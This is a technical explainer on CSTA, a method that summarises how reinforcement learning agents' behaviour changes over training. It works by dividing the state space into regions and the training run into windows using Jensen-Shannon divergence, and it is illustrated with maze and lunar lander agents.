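The value of α determines only when CSA stops. It does not affect which cut is best in any round, since CSA subtracts the same amount from every candidate. No value is obviously correct, so it is useful that a developer can run CSA once with a very small α, record the JSD after each cut, and then see where CSA would have stopped with any larger value. Bewley and colleagues used 0.05 for both the maze and the landing task, and got 12 regions each time.

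A fixed charge per region works only if the benefit of further regions eventually falls below it. In an appendix, Bewley and colleagues argue that the JSD grows roughly as the logarithm of m. They consider two equally weighted stages and a region that both agents enter and leave equally often. In the best case, a cut divides the region so that the first agent only ever visits one part and the second agent only visits the other. Every transition that starts or ends in the region then identifies its stage, so

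increase in JSD = (share of transitions starting in the region + share entering it from elsewhere) × 1 bit

If CSA picked the region at random, the first share would average 1/m. The second share is small if the agent usually stays in the same region from one step to the next, as it probably does in the maze. The average increase is then about 1/m bits, so the total grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is roughly logarithmic. If moves between regions aren't assumed to be rare, the same reasoning shows only that growth is at most linear, a limit Bewley and colleagues call extremely generous.

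The argument describes how much a single cut could achieve, but successive cuts cannot each achieve that much. The JSD between two equally weighted stages is at most one bit, and a perfect first cut would already reach that maximum. A simpler argument is that the JSD cannot exceed the entropy of the mixture of all stages. With m regions and the extra state for endings, there are m(m + 1) possible moves, so that entropy is at most log₂ m(m + 1). This limit is 7.3 bits for 12 regions and 13.3 bits for 100. It holds for any number of stages and any way of making the cuts, so a linear penalty on the number of regions must eventually outweigh the benefit of adding more.

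Bewley and colleagues also tested the growth on simulated data. They generated 100 random walks of 100 steps each in a unit square. Each walk started at a random point and moved at a fixed average velocity with random noise added. This velocity's direction turned gradually through 270 degrees from the first walk to the last, so only walks close together in the sequence behaved similarly. They made four such datasets with different speeds and amounts of noise, then compared CSA's cuts with random ones.

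In every dataset, the JSD rose more and more slowly as the number of regions grew, and CSA's cuts always gave a higher JSD than random cuts. CSA's advantage is to be expected, since it chooses cuts to raise the JSD and the test measured the JSD on the same data. The result shows that the search works, but not whether people would find the resulting regions more informative. Bewley and colleagues expect the advantage to be much larger in practical tasks, where the dynamics are more complex.

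### The same kind of tree for a single agent

CSA developed from *TripleTree*, which Bewley and Lawry published in 2021 as a tool for understanding one agent with a fixed policy. TripleTree extends CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, and also divides the state space into boxes one cut at a time. Each observation consists of a state, an action and a reward, in the order in which they occurred.

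A good region in *TripleTree* is one in which the agent behaves consistently. Bewley and Lawry measure this with three kinds of impurity, each of which is low when the observations in a region are alike:

- Action impurity measures how much the agent's actions vary.
- Value impurity measures how much the later rewards vary, after discounting the more distant ones.
- State-change impurity measures how much the state's movement from one step to the next varies.

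The user gives each measure a weight. Putting all the weight on actions produces an ordinary model of the policy, while putting it all on state change produces a model of how the agent moves. The algorithm picks the region with the most total impurity, weighted by its number of observations, and then finds the best cut inside it, repeating this until it reaches a set number of regions. It calculates how often the agent moves between regions only after it has grown the tree.

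CSA, by contrast, uses those moves to decide where to cut, aiming to find regions that agents used differently at different stages of training. Suppose an agent always braked at x = 5 throughout training. *TripleTree* would probably place a boundary there because the action changes at that point. CSA would gain nothing from that boundary because the action changed in the same way throughout training. Now suppose the agent accelerates steadily on both sides of x = 5 but only began to visit the right-hand side late in training. There would be a reason for CSA to cut there, but not for a tree based on actions alone.

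The difference also affects how many regions are needed. For the landing task, Bewley and Lawry used 100,000 observations of a trained agent and chose a tree with 450 regions because that size predicted new observations well. CSA used 12 for the same task. So few regions would predict an agent's next action poorly, but they may be enough to distinguish early from late behaviour, and a person can look at all of them.

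The larger tree can reveal behaviour that CSA may leave out. It showed that the trained lander earned more reward when it approached from the left than from the right, although the task is symmetrical. Such a bias would add nothing to the JSD if the agent had it throughout training. A developer who needs to know what the finished agent does, as well as what changed, may want to use both methods.

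### Boxes and diagonal boundaries

Both methods split the state space along one variable at a time, so every region is a box that a person can describe with a few limits, such as "x above 8 and y above 7". Boxes are awkward when the important boundary depends on two variables together. For example, whether a lander is falling too fast depends on its height, so the boundary between safe and unsafe descents would slope or curve on a chart of speed against height.

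Boxes can only approximate a sloping boundary in steps. If the true boundary is the diagonal of a square, six equal vertical strips, each with one horizontal cut, use 12 regions and still put about 4 per cent of the square on the wrong side. A single diagonal cut would use two regions and make no error. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), which uses trees to plan bridge maintenance, notes that ordinary trees often become too deep to read easily in such cases. CSA may instead stop early and leave a rough boundary, because every step must raise the JSD by more than α.

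Oblique trees compare a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, which allows sloping cuts. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) used such trees to imitate trained agents on nine control tasks. The trees performed at least as well as ordinary decision trees, and were much smaller on all but one task. Some of this advantage comes from giving each region its own linear formula for the action, rather than from the sloping cuts. Cubist, an older method, is a fairer comparison because it also uses linear formulas but cuts on one variable at a time. Its rewards were similar on most tasks, but its models were consistently larger.

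The search for sloping cuts is much harder. *CART-ELC* (2025) gives an upper limit of 2^D × (n choose D) on the number of ways such a cut can divide n points in D dimensions. For 150,000 points in the maze's two dimensions, the limit is about 45 billion, compared with at most 300,000 for horizontal and vertical cuts. *ORCAID* therefore tries random cuts and improves on the best one. It still took about 30 minutes on a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, while the ordinary tree took 15 seconds.

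A sloping cut such as "0.6 × height − 1.3 × speed is below 0.2" is also harder to understand than a single-variable cut such as "height is below 0.2". *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) judges trees with single-variable cuts substantially easier to interpret, though the trees it compares them with also split each decision across several branches by probability. *ORCAID* scored better than ordinary trees for interpretability, but language models did the scoring, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a human survey for later.

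Regions of other shapes have the same difficulty. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) placed points in the state space and assigned each state to the nearest one. Three or four regions were usually enough for a small navigation task, but the landing task needed about 56. They acknowledge that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight. Bewley and colleagues suggest extending CSA to regions that are not boxes, but also warn that these may be harder to interpret.

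Boxes seem the better default for a summary that people have to read. If a developer suspects that a combination of variables matters, the developer can add it to the state as an extra variable, which is easier than using oblique cuts. CSA could then cut directly along a variable such as "speed relative to height", and the region would still have a simple description.

### Cuts that only help in pairs

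CSA is a greedy algorithm, meaning it takes the best immediate step and never revises it. It can therefore miss two cuts that are useful only in combination. For example, in a square room divided into four equal quarters, the early agent might spend half its episodes in the bottom-left quarter and half in the top-right, while the late agent splits its episodes equally between the other two. Both agents move evenly around each quarter they visit.

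Any single vertical or horizontal cut across the room leaves the same proportions of early and late transitions on both sides, so the JSD stays at zero. Every gain is therefore negative once α is subtracted, and CSA stops with one region. Dividing the room into its four quarters would give the maximum JSD of one bit, because each quarter contains transitions from only one stage, and the penalties for the three cuts would total only 0.15.

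This is a version of the XOR problem, a standard difficulty for decision trees. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that on such data a greedy tree makes its first cut at random, whereas a tree forced to start at the midline classifies everything correctly with one more level of cuts. Irrelevant variables make the problem worse. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) gives an example where four leaves are enough, but a greedy method that scores each variable by its correlation with the answer may build a tree whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

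An exact balance like this is unlikely in a real training log, because an agent that learns to reach a goal usually spends more time near it, and a single cut can detect that. But a symmetrical task could come close. An untrained lander might drift left when it is left of the pad and right when it is right of it, while a trained one moves back towards the pad from either side. Neither position nor horizontal velocity alone would reveal much about the stage of training, but the two together would reveal a lot.

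One remedy is to look ahead by searching over pairs of cuts. In the room, this search would find that a cut along the midline followed by a second cut in one half raises the JSD by 0.5 bits, far more than the penalty for two regions. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that on some classification problems, trees built with lookahead are almost perfectly accurate while greedy ones do little better than chance. However, the search is larger. In the maze, the first round would have to test nearly 60,000 ordered pairs of cuts instead of 198 single cuts. That is manageable for two variables, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Bewley and his co-authors made a similar point about a later tree method in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which calls for moving "beyond locally-greedy split criteria".

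Bewley and colleagues suggest that CSA could "seed" the partition with regions of interest, such as goals and penalties. Like the forced first cut, this could help because later cuts would start from boundaries that the greedy search might never have chosen. It would also guarantee that the goal and the penalty region are separate, which matters when both kinds of ending lead to the same terminal state. However, the user must know in advance which regions are important, and the summary would depend more on what the user expected to find.

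Later cuts can also make earlier ones unnecessary, but CSA never removes a cut. *ORCAID* merges neighbouring regions after growing its tree, which reduced its model of one simple task to two rules. CSA could similarly merge any two regions whose separation adds less than α to the JSD, although the merged regions would not always be boxes.

### States without meaningful axes

None of these changes would make CSA useful for an agent whose state is an image, because an object moving across the screen changes different pixels at every step. Bewley and Lawry avoid this problem in *TripleTree* by assuming that every state variable has a straightforward meaning, and they acknowledge that this skips a challenging stage of the work.

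The usual solution is to extract meaningful variables first. Deproost and colleagues describe INTERPRETER, which builds oblique trees for Atari games from extracted features instead of raw pixels. CSA could also use extracted features, such as the ball and paddle positions. The summary would then depend on the extraction as well as the log, and CSA could not detect behaviour changes that the chosen features don't capture.

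Adding actions and rewards to the state, as Bewley and colleagues propose, would increase the search only in proportion to the number of variables, but it would also let CSA split along the new variables. With the same α, the algorithm might use some of its regions to separate different actions in the same place, and a reader could no longer draw the result as a simple map of the maze.

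## Dividing training into periods

After CSA divides the maze into 12 regions, there are still 750 tables of transition probabilities, one per episode. That is too many to read, and each table is based on very little data. The second stage of CSTA therefore groups consecutive episodes into time windows and pools the transitions in each window into a single table.

### Cutting the training run

A window's joint distribution is the weighted average of its episodes' joint distributions. When each episode is weighted by its number of transitions, this is the same as adding up the episodes' counts and dividing by their total.

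CSTA begins this stage with one window that covers the whole training run. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is then zero, because there is nothing to compare the window with. The algorithm tests the possible cut points, makes the cut with the largest gain, and then searches the resulting windows in the same way:

gain = JSD between windows after the cut − JSD before the cut − β

The penalty β discourages extra windows just as α discourages extra regions. With m regions and n windows, the full objective is JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1).

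The user also sets a minimum width ε, and CSTA ignores any cut that would leave a window with fewer than ε episodes. This avoids windows with too little data to estimate a table. For the maze, Bewley and colleagues set ε to 25, which leaves 701 possible cut points in the first round and allows at most 30 windows. The search ends when no remaining cut has a positive gain, or when ε rules out every cut.

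### Why the regions come first

Each stage depends on the other. With only one region, every move either stays in that region or ends the episode, so cuts in time could reveal only changes in episode length. With only one time window, every division of the state space has a JSD of zero. If a search started with one region and one window and added whichever cut helped most, it would probably stop immediately.

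CSTA avoids this by giving CSA a provisional set of narrow windows, which it discards once the regions are fixed. Bewley and colleagues recommend using as many of these windows as the data allow. The windows should be wide enough that the tables are not mostly zeros, but narrow enough that changes in behaviour are not averaged out. In both of their experiments, they used each episode as a provisional window.

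The drawback is that regions which distinguish the provisional windows may not distinguish the final ones. Suppose an agent starts each episode at random in the left or right half of a square room and stays in that half. It spends 50 per cent of its time in the upper part of the room during the first half of training and 80 per cent during the second. It rarely crosses between the upper and lower parts.

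If every episode is a separate window, a vertical cut down the middle of the room raises the JSD by one bit, because each episode is entirely on one side. A horizontal cut raises it by only 0.073 bits, so CSA makes the vertical cut. Cutting either half horizontally would then affect only half the data and add about 0.037 bits. This is less than a penalty of 0.05, so CSA stops. But the agent is equally likely to be on the left or the right throughout training, so the second stage has no real difference to find, even though the agent's behaviour changed.

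A joint search over regions and windows could find the horizontal cut together with a cut halfway through training, because the pair raises the JSD by 0.073 bits, more than the combined penalty of 0.06. Wider provisional windows would also work here. With blocks of 20 episodes, the vertical cut would add only about 0.04 bits, so CSA would choose the horizontal one. CSA could also be rerun with the final windows as the provisional ones, but only if the first run found at least two windows.

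### What a cut is worth

The gain from a cut in time has a simple formula, which Bewley and colleagues derive in an appendix. Let M be the mixture of all the windows, ρ_w the weight of window w, and J_w its joint distribution. Before the cut,

JSD = H(M) − Σ_w ρ_w H(J_w)

Now cut window w into an earlier part a and a later part b. The weights of the parts add up to ρ_w, and J_w is the weighted average of J_a and J_b. The mixture M contains the same transitions as before, so H(M) does not change, and neither do the terms for the other windows. The increase in JSD is therefore

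ρ_w H(J_w) − ρ_a H(J_a) − ρ_b H(J_b)

Taking out the factor ρ_w leaves the entropy of a mixture minus the average entropy of its parts, which is itself a JSD:

increase = ρ_w × JSD(J_a, J_b | ρ_a/ρ_w, ρ_b/ρ_w)

The increase is the window's share of the data multiplied by the divergence between its two parts. In the earlier two-region example, the early and late behaviour differed by 0.099 bits. If these were the two halves of a window with 30 per cent of the transitions, splitting it between them would add 0.030 bits, three times a β of 0.01. In a window with 8 per cent of the transitions, the same change would add only 0.008 bits, which is less than β, so CSTA would not split the window.

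The divergence between two parts is at most one bit, so the increase cannot exceed ρ_w bits. A window with less than 1 per cent of the transitions therefore can't be cut when β is 0.01 bits, however much the behaviour changed. With n windows, the average weight is 1/n, so the maximum increase from cutting a randomly chosen window also averages 1/n bits. The JSD should therefore grow roughly as the logarithm of n, and Bewley and colleagues saw growth slow in a similar way in their simulated random walks.

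With this formula, the search also takes less computation than the search for regions. Cutting one window does not change the gains from cutting the others, so the next round only has to test the two new windows.

If the agent behaves the same way throughout a window, the two parts have the same true distribution, so the gain is −β wherever the cut falls. Bewley and colleagues mean this when they say that splitting a stationary window gains nothing in expectation. In the landing task, CSTA made no cuts in the first 250 episodes, when the agent acted at random. With a finite log, however, the two parts will differ slightly by chance. Because the measured JSD cannot be negative, these differences make its average slightly above zero, and β has to be large enough to outweigh them.

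### The ten windows of the maze

In the maze, CSTA made its first cut at episode 397, a little after the middle of training. With β = 0.01, it stopped after nine cuts, leaving ten windows. Each cut must have raised the JSD by more than 0.01, so the final divergence between windows was above 0.09.

Bewley and colleagues plotted the boundaries on the learning curve and found that these lined up with various jumps and changes of direction in the curve. They take this as an encouraging sign that the method divides learning into periods of similar behaviour. CSTA did not have access to the rewards, so the method does not guarantee this match. The match is also plausible, since an agent that starts reaching the goal more often must change its movements.

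But they compared the boundaries with the jumps in reward by eye, and some matches would occur by chance. About a quarter of the training run lies within ten episodes of one of the nine boundaries, so a jump at a random time would have about a one-in-four chance of being that close to one. A stronger test would list the jumps in advance and compare the actual boundaries with randomly placed ones. Even then, a boundary without a jump need not be an error, because behaviour can change without affecting the reward.

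### The same procedure in DNA

Since the 1990s, researchers have used a very similar procedure to divide DNA, whose composition varies along a chromosome, into stretches with roughly constant composition. *Genome Divergence Based on Entropic Segmentation of DNA* (Bernaola-Galván, Carpena and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version. For every position in the sequence, a program calculates the JSD between the letter frequencies to the left and right. It cuts the sequence at the position with the highest JSD if such a high value would be unlikely in a random sequence, then repeats the procedure on each piece.

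The method can recover boundaries known from other evidence. *Characterisation of Inactivation Domains and Evolutionary Strata in Human X Chromosome* (Kelkar, Thakur and colleagues, 2009) compared its cuts with seven boundaries that biologists had already reported, mostly between sections of the X chromosome with different evolutionary histories. The chromosome is about 155 million DNA letters long. Five of the boundaries were within 1.1 million letters of a cut, and the other two were within 2.3 million. Like CSTA, the program used in the paper had a minimum segment size.

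The earliest DNA methods compared the frequencies of single letters. Thakur and two colleagues later treated each segment as a Markov chain, in which the probability of a letter depends on the letters before it. Cheong, Stodghill and colleagues (2009), in *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences*, developed a similar version. Suppose each letter depends only on the one before it. Let N(x,x') be the number of times x' follows x in the whole sequence, and P(x'|x) the corresponding conditional probability. With L and R for the parts to the left and right of a possible cut, their divergence is

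Δ = Σ_x,x' [N_L(x,x') log P_L(x'|x) + N_R(x,x') log P_R(x'|x) − N(x,x') log P(x'|x)]

This is a log-likelihood ratio. The first two terms sum to the log-probability of the sequence when each part has its own table of transition probabilities. The last term subtracts the log-probability of the sequence when both parts share a single table. A large value means separate tables fit much better.

CSTA uses joint probabilities instead of conditional ones, so its JSD also includes changes in visitation, which Δ leaves out. In the two-region example, leaving them out reduces the evidence for separate tables from about 20 bits to about 5.

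Cheong and colleagues also give a joint version, which treats each pair of letters as a single symbol, but they prefer the Markov chain because it has fewer probabilities to estimate and doesn't treat neighbouring pairs as independent. Neighbouring transitions in an agent's log also depend on each other, because one ends where the next begins. The joint version could therefore exaggerate the evidence for a boundary if the agent happened to spend several episodes in an unusual place. A developer who wanted boundaries only where the agent's next moves changed could use Δ for the second stage of CSTA and leave the rest unchanged.

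The stopping rules also differ. The DNA methods usually stop when the evidence for another boundary is too weak, whereas β sets a minimum size for the change. When every transition has equal weight, the smallest increase in log-likelihood that CSTA accepts is β multiplied by the number of transitions. For a log of 100,000 transitions, a β of 0.01 would require an increase of at least 1,000. By contrast, in *Macroeconomic Phase Transitions Detected from the Dow Jones Industrial Average Time Series*, Wong, Lian and Cheong (2009) used a threshold of 10 to divide 11 years of share prices, then checked the segments by eye.

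CSTA may therefore place no boundary at a small or brief change, even when there is strong evidence for it. This is reasonable for a short summary, but it means that behaviour may have changed even where there is no boundary. Recording more data from each stage would not fix this, because β applies to the average per transition.

### Boundaries that depend on their surroundings

Each cut in the recursive procedure is the best division of one piece left by the earlier cuts. Cheong and colleagues found that this can produce a poor set of boundaries when the procedure stops early. They built an artificial sequence from ten segments with known composition and removed all random variation. The first round of cutting found the third-strongest boundary, as measured by the divergence between the segments on either side. The strongest appeared only in the third round.

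The first boundary is judged by comparing everything on its left with everything on its right. Later cuts shorten the pieces on either side, so it may end up separating two short stretches that are much alike. A boundary that looked important at first can therefore become weak, while another becomes strong. An early remedy was to reject any new cut that made an existing boundary statistically insignificant, but Cheong and colleagues point out that this may exclude a strong new boundary to protect a weak old one.

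The position of a cut can also depend on distant parts of the sequence. In *The Context Sensitivity Problem in Biological Sequence Segmentation*, Cheong, Stodghill and colleagues (2009) removed the last 5 per cent of the ten-segment sequence, and the first cut moved from 85 per cent of the way along the original sequence to 35 per cent. A similar effect in the maze could move the first boundary by hundreds of episodes if training had ended about 40 episodes earlier. Kelkar and colleagues saw a milder effect in real DNA, where masking repeated sequences reversed the order of the two most prominent peaks on the X chromosome.

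Repetition is the worst case. Suppose an agent alternates between habits A and B over four equal periods (ABAB). A cut in the middle leaves one period of each habit on each side, so the JSD there is zero even though behaviour changes sharply. Cheong and colleagues found that in longer repeating sequences, every second boundary can be missed for this reason. An agent that repeatedly lost and regained a skill would produce this pattern.

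The search can also miss a brief relapse. Suppose an agent spends 20 per cent of its time in region A throughout 750 episodes of equal length, except for 25 episodes in the middle, when it spends 80 per cent there. Two cuts would isolate the relapse and raise the JSD by about 0.038 bits, counting only visitation, which is well above the penalty of 0.02 for two cuts when β is 0.01. But the best single cut leaves the relapse in a window of nearly 400 episodes and adds only 0.0016 bits, less than the penalty of 0.01 for one cut. CSTA would therefore stop with one window, and the summary would not show the relapse.

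### Moving boundaries after making them

Cheong and colleagues propose adjusting the existing boundaries after each round of cuts. Their simpler method moves one boundary at a time to the point between its two neighbours where the JSD between the segments on either side is highest. Each move can change the best position for the neighbouring boundaries, so the program repeats the process until no boundary moves, then looks for new cuts.

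As boundaries were added to the *E. coli* genome, most of the existing ones hardly moved, but a few moved a long way. Adding the eleventh shifted one of the others by 418,064 letters, or 9 per cent of the genome. Once there were 29, a boundary returned to the old position. Cheong and colleagues suggest that boundaries that stay in place are more trustworthy than those that keep moving.

Wong and colleagues used the same adjustment on the Dow Jones index, which shows that the idea also works for events in time. They found 116 segments using changes in points and 119 using changes in the logarithm of the index. The two analyses shared 85 boundaries to within a day.

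Bewley and colleagues do not adjust their boundaries, and the DNA researchers did not study learning agents, so the benefit of adjustment for training histories is inferred from the similarity of the methods. The gain formula supports part of this inference. Removing a boundary between two windows lowers the JSD, and putting it back in the best position raises the JSD by at least as much, so an adjustment never lowers CSTA's objective. However, adjustment would not find the brief relapse, because there is no boundary to move.

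An exact search would find the best division. Bernaola-Galván and colleagues note that dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller problems, can find the optimal set of DNA segments. They don't use it because the computation grows with the square of the sequence length and the number of segments must be known in advance. Neither is a serious obstacle for the maze, because its 750 episodes form only 281,625 possible windows and β can determine the number of windows.

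Because H(M) is fixed, maximising the objective for a given set of regions means minimising the weighted entropies of the windows plus the penalties. Let F(j) be the lowest total cost for the first j episodes, with F(0) = 0. Then

F(j) = min over i < j of [F(i) + ρ(i,j) H(J(i,j)) + β]

where (i,j) is the window from episode i + 1 to episode j. The program calculates F for each episode in turn and records the best i. It can then trace the boundaries back from the last episode, and it can enforce ε by skipping windows that are too short. This charges β for the first window as well, which adds the same amount to every solution and so doesn't affect the result. The answer would be the best set of windows for the chosen regions, though CSA might still have chosen poor regions.

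### Gradual change

CSTA represents behaviour as constant within each window, with a sudden change at each boundary. Learning is often more gradual. Suppose the share of time an agent spends in region A rises steadily from 20 to 80 per cent over 750 episodes. If we again count only visitation, the best first cut is in the middle and raises the JSD by 0.066 bits. The best cut in either half would add 0.009 bits, so with a β of 0.01 bits, CSTA stops at two windows. The summary shows the agent spending 35 per cent of its time in A until the middle of training and 65 per cent afterwards, although nothing unusual happened at that point.

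With a β of 0.005, the same steady change would produce four windows, so the number of windows doesn't measure how many distinct phases the agent went through. The share market study had a related problem. Its two analyses of the Dow Jones index disagreed mostly in volatile periods. For example, one analysis divided the period from March 2001 to June 2002 into 18 segments, and the other divided it into 10. Wong and colleagues suspect that the fluctuations in those periods were changing too much for a series of constant segments to describe them well.

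A sharp peak in the curve of JSD against cut position suggests a sudden change, while a broad hump suggests a gradual one. In the example of steady change, moving the cut 75 episodes earlier reduces the increase in JSD by only 4 per cent. If the agent had jumped from 35 to 65 per cent in the middle, the same move would reduce it by about a third. CSTA already calculates these JSD values during its search, so a developer could plot the curve for each boundary.

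Bewley and colleagues also suggest fuzzy windows, which would let an episode belong partly to one window and partly to the next. The shares could shift over many episodes, allowing the summary to follow a smooth trend. They warn that the result may be harder to interpret, since a reader could no longer assign each episode to a single table. A plot of a few important probabilities over time, smoothed with a moving average over neighbouring episodes, would be a simpler way to check whether a boundary marks a real, sudden change.

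## What the method showed about two learning agents

CSTA chooses the regions and windows and produces one table of transition probabilities per window, but a person still has to read the tables. Bewley and colleagues read them for the maze agent and for a second agent that learned to land a simulated craft. They drew the tables as graphs and bar charts, then described in words what had changed.

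### How the agents learned

Both agents used soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that stores recent transitions and trains on small random samples of them. It also rewards the agent for varying its actions in the same state, so the policy stays partly random.

The algorithm discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, so the +100 reward for reaching the maze's goal is worth about 45 to an agent 80 steps away and about 15 to one 190 steps away. Discounting therefore rewards the agent for finding shorter routes even when it already reaches the goal in every episode and its learning curve is flat.

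| | Maze | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 8 |
| Longest possible episode | 200 steps | 400 steps |
| Episodes | 750 with learning | 250 with a random policy, then 250 with learning |
| Penalty per region (α) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Penalty per window (β) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Minimum window (ε) | 25 episodes | 15 episodes |
| Regions found | 12 | 12 |
| Windows found | 10 | 6 |

Soft actor-critic normally updates the policy after every step, but Bewley and colleagues made all the updates at the end of each episode. With ordinary updates, 750 episodes of up to 200 steps could produce 150,000 policies, each with a single recorded transition, which is too little data to estimate a table.

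Ordinary updates would also make it unclear which policy caused a visit. Suppose one policy steers the marker into a corner, and the next policy would never go there. The next policy's only recorded move would still start in the corner, so the visit would count toward the wrong policy. Keeping the policy fixed for a whole episode avoids this, because everything the agent does after its starting point results from that policy and the environment.

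CSTA could still run on an ordinary log if a developer labelled the transitions by episode instead of by policy. Each episode's table would average over up to 200 slightly different policies. The resulting error is probably small, because a single update usually changes a policy very little.

However, the modification may have affected learning. An agent that got stuck in a corner kept the same policy until the episode ended, while ordinary updates might have freed it partway through. Some failures in the maze could therefore have lasted longer than in ordinary training. Bewley and colleagues do not compare the modified training with the ordinary version.

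### How to read the displays

The simplest display is a map of the maze divided into 12 regions, with numbers that serve only as labels. A tree diagram gives the same information as a series of questions. The reader starts at the top with whether y is below 3.0, follows the branch for the answer, and reaches a region after a few more questions. The map is easier to use for the maze, but a flat map cannot show splits in eight variables, so the tree is more useful for the lander.

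A transition graph describes one window, with a node for each region and an arrow for each kind of move between regions. Bewley and colleagues draw a node darker if the agent spent more time in that region, and an arrow darker if that move made up a larger share of all the window's transitions.

The shade of an arrow therefore shows a joint probability, which readers could easily mistake for the probability of that move once the agent is in the region. In the earlier example, the arrow from region A to region B would be equally dark in both graphs, even though the agent became much more likely to leave A. To notice the change, a reader would also have to see that the node for A had become much paler.

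Two stacked bar charts cover all the windows, with one bar per window. In the visitation chart, the segments of each bar show the share of time the agent spent in each region. In the exit chart, they show the conditional probabilities of moves out of one region, which is region 6 for the maze. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes the exit chart as showing where episodes end, but according to the original caption, it shows moves out of a single region.

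The visitation chart counts steps, so long episodes take up more of each bar than short ones. Suppose nine episodes in ten reach the goal in 50 steps, and the tenth stays in a corner for all 200 steps. The corner would fill 31 per cent of the bar even though the agent failed in only 10 per cent of its episodes. The regions also differ in size, so equal segments do not mean that the agent covered the maze evenly.

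### What changed in the maze

Bewley and colleagues compare the transition graphs for window 3 and the final window, window 10. The later graph is sparser and less symmetric. An agent that wanders often moves both ways between neighbouring regions, while one that heads for the goal moves mostly one way. They interpret the difference as a general trend towards goal-directed behaviour.

Some individual arrows support this. Moves from region 3 to region 6, which bring the agent closer to the goal, became more common. Moves from region 9 to region 5, which lead towards a corner or dead end, became rarer.

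The visitation chart helps explain these two changes. The agent spent about the same share of its time in region 3 throughout training, so the darker arrow from 3 to 6 must mean that an agent in region 3 had become more likely to move to region 6. Visits to region 9 fell, however, so the arrow from 9 to 5 could have faded because the agent was rarely in region 9, even if it behaved the same way whenever it was there. An exit chart for region 9 would show whether its behaviour there had changed, but Bewley and colleagues include one only for region 6.

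Region 6 is a sensible choice because it covers a junction at the upper wall, where the agent has to learn a sharp right turn. The agent's moves out of this region shifted until most led to region 4, which indicates that it had learned to turn past the wall. The visitation chart fits this because the agent at first divided its time roughly equally among the regions, then gradually spent more of it in region 4 and less in regions 2, 7 and 9. Near the end of training, it also learned to slide along the upper edge of the maze, through region 8, to the goal.

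The agent also had setbacks. In window 6, moves from region 6 to region 11 briefly became much more common, when the agent often got stuck below the upper wall. Visits to region 1, in the bottom-left corner, rose during two separate periods when the agent failed to leave the corner. By window 10, the agent no longer entered region 1 from other regions, and when an episode started there, it always left through region 5.

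These setbacks are the best evidence from the maze that the summary adds information that the learning curve lacks. An agent stuck below the wall and an agent stuck in the corner both score zero when time runs out, so a fall in the curve could come from either. The bar charts show where the agent got stuck and roughly when, so a developer would know which episodes to replay and which part of the maze to watch.

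The summary does not show why the agent went back to the corner after it had mostly stopped getting stuck there. One possible cause is the learning algorithm's limited memory, which held 20,000 transitions, or the last 100 episodes if all of them ran to the time limit. The agent might have lost a skill after the relevant experience dropped out of memory. Testing this would require examining the memory's contents or training again with a larger memory.

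A developer also has to know where to look to find such details. The ten windows allow 45 possible pairs of transition graphs, and there are 12 possible exit charts, one for each region. Bewley and colleagues do not explain why they chose window 3, and they could pick out region 6 because they knew where the walls were. In an unfamiliar task, a developer could rank the regions by how much the next move from each one contributes to the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), then start with the exit charts for the highest-ranked regions.

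### The lunar lander

The second task, LunarLander, comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. A craft starts in a narrow zone above a landing pad, with a slightly random angle and velocity, and the agent controls its main and side engines. The eight state variables are the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its angle, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. In addition to rewards for smooth flight, the agent receives 100 points for a successful landing and a 100-point penalty for crashing or drifting out of bounds.

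For the first 250 episodes, the craft followed a random policy and learned nothing. Bewley and colleagues included this phase to check the time windows, since a method that detects changes in behaviour should find none there. All five cuts in time fell after learning began and before the reward settled at about 150. Five cuts placed at random would all land in the second half of the run only about 3 per cent of the time.

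The check has limited power because CSTA makes no cut when the difference is too small to outweigh β. If random episodes lasted 80 steps on average and later ones 200, the random phase would contain 29 per cent of the transitions, and CSTA would divide it only if the JSD between its two parts were above about 0.035. Passing the check would mean that chance differences stayed below this level. It would not show that the cuts in the learning phase were in the right places. One could test their placement by joining logs from two different trained policies and measuring how far CSTA's cut was from the join.

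### How the landing changed

The first cut in the state space was close to the vertical line through the centre of the pad. Other cuts were about 0.1 and 0.2 units to either side of it, with those at 0.2 near the two flags. The cuts roughly match the symmetry of the task, although CSA was given no information about it. Region 5 on the left and region 2 on the right cover the area just above the pad where a correct landing takes place.

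In the first window, the craft spent most of its time drifting outwards from the centre, but the agent rapidly unlearned this. Visits to the two landing regions increased, while visits to several other regions rose and fell before settling down. Bewley and colleagues then used the transition graphs for all six windows to follow what happened on the left-hand side:

1. The craft moved left while tilted too far over, in region 3.
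2. It began to drift left more slowly, passing through regions 10, 7 and 1.
3. For a short time, it stopped approaching from the left.
4. It settled on landing in region 5, usually after a curved approach through regions 1 and 7.

The paper's separate analysis of single episodes gives some detail about the third step. The agent favoured the left in window 2, but in window 3 it never moved from region 10 to region 7. The learning curve could not show this change of side, because approaches from the left and right can earn the same total reward.

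Bewley and colleagues say that their method automatically finds such a story, which would normally take a laborious review of the training history. The method does produce the counts and the cuts automatically, but they chose to follow the left-hand side, and phrases such as "over-rotated" depend on labels they wrote for the regions. They also do not measure how long a person would need to find the same story by watching recordings.

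Some of the labels need checking against the reward. Region 5 covers positions where a landing should happen, but a craft can hover there without landing, and a crash leads to the same terminal state as a landing. The learning curve supports the label here, because the reward rose and stabilised as visits to the landing regions increased.

### Why most cuts concerned horizontal motion

Eight of the 11 cuts divided the state space by horizontal position or horizontal velocity. Bewley and colleagues take this to mean that most of the change during training was in horizontal motion. They suggest that vertical motion stayed much the same because it depends largely on gravity.

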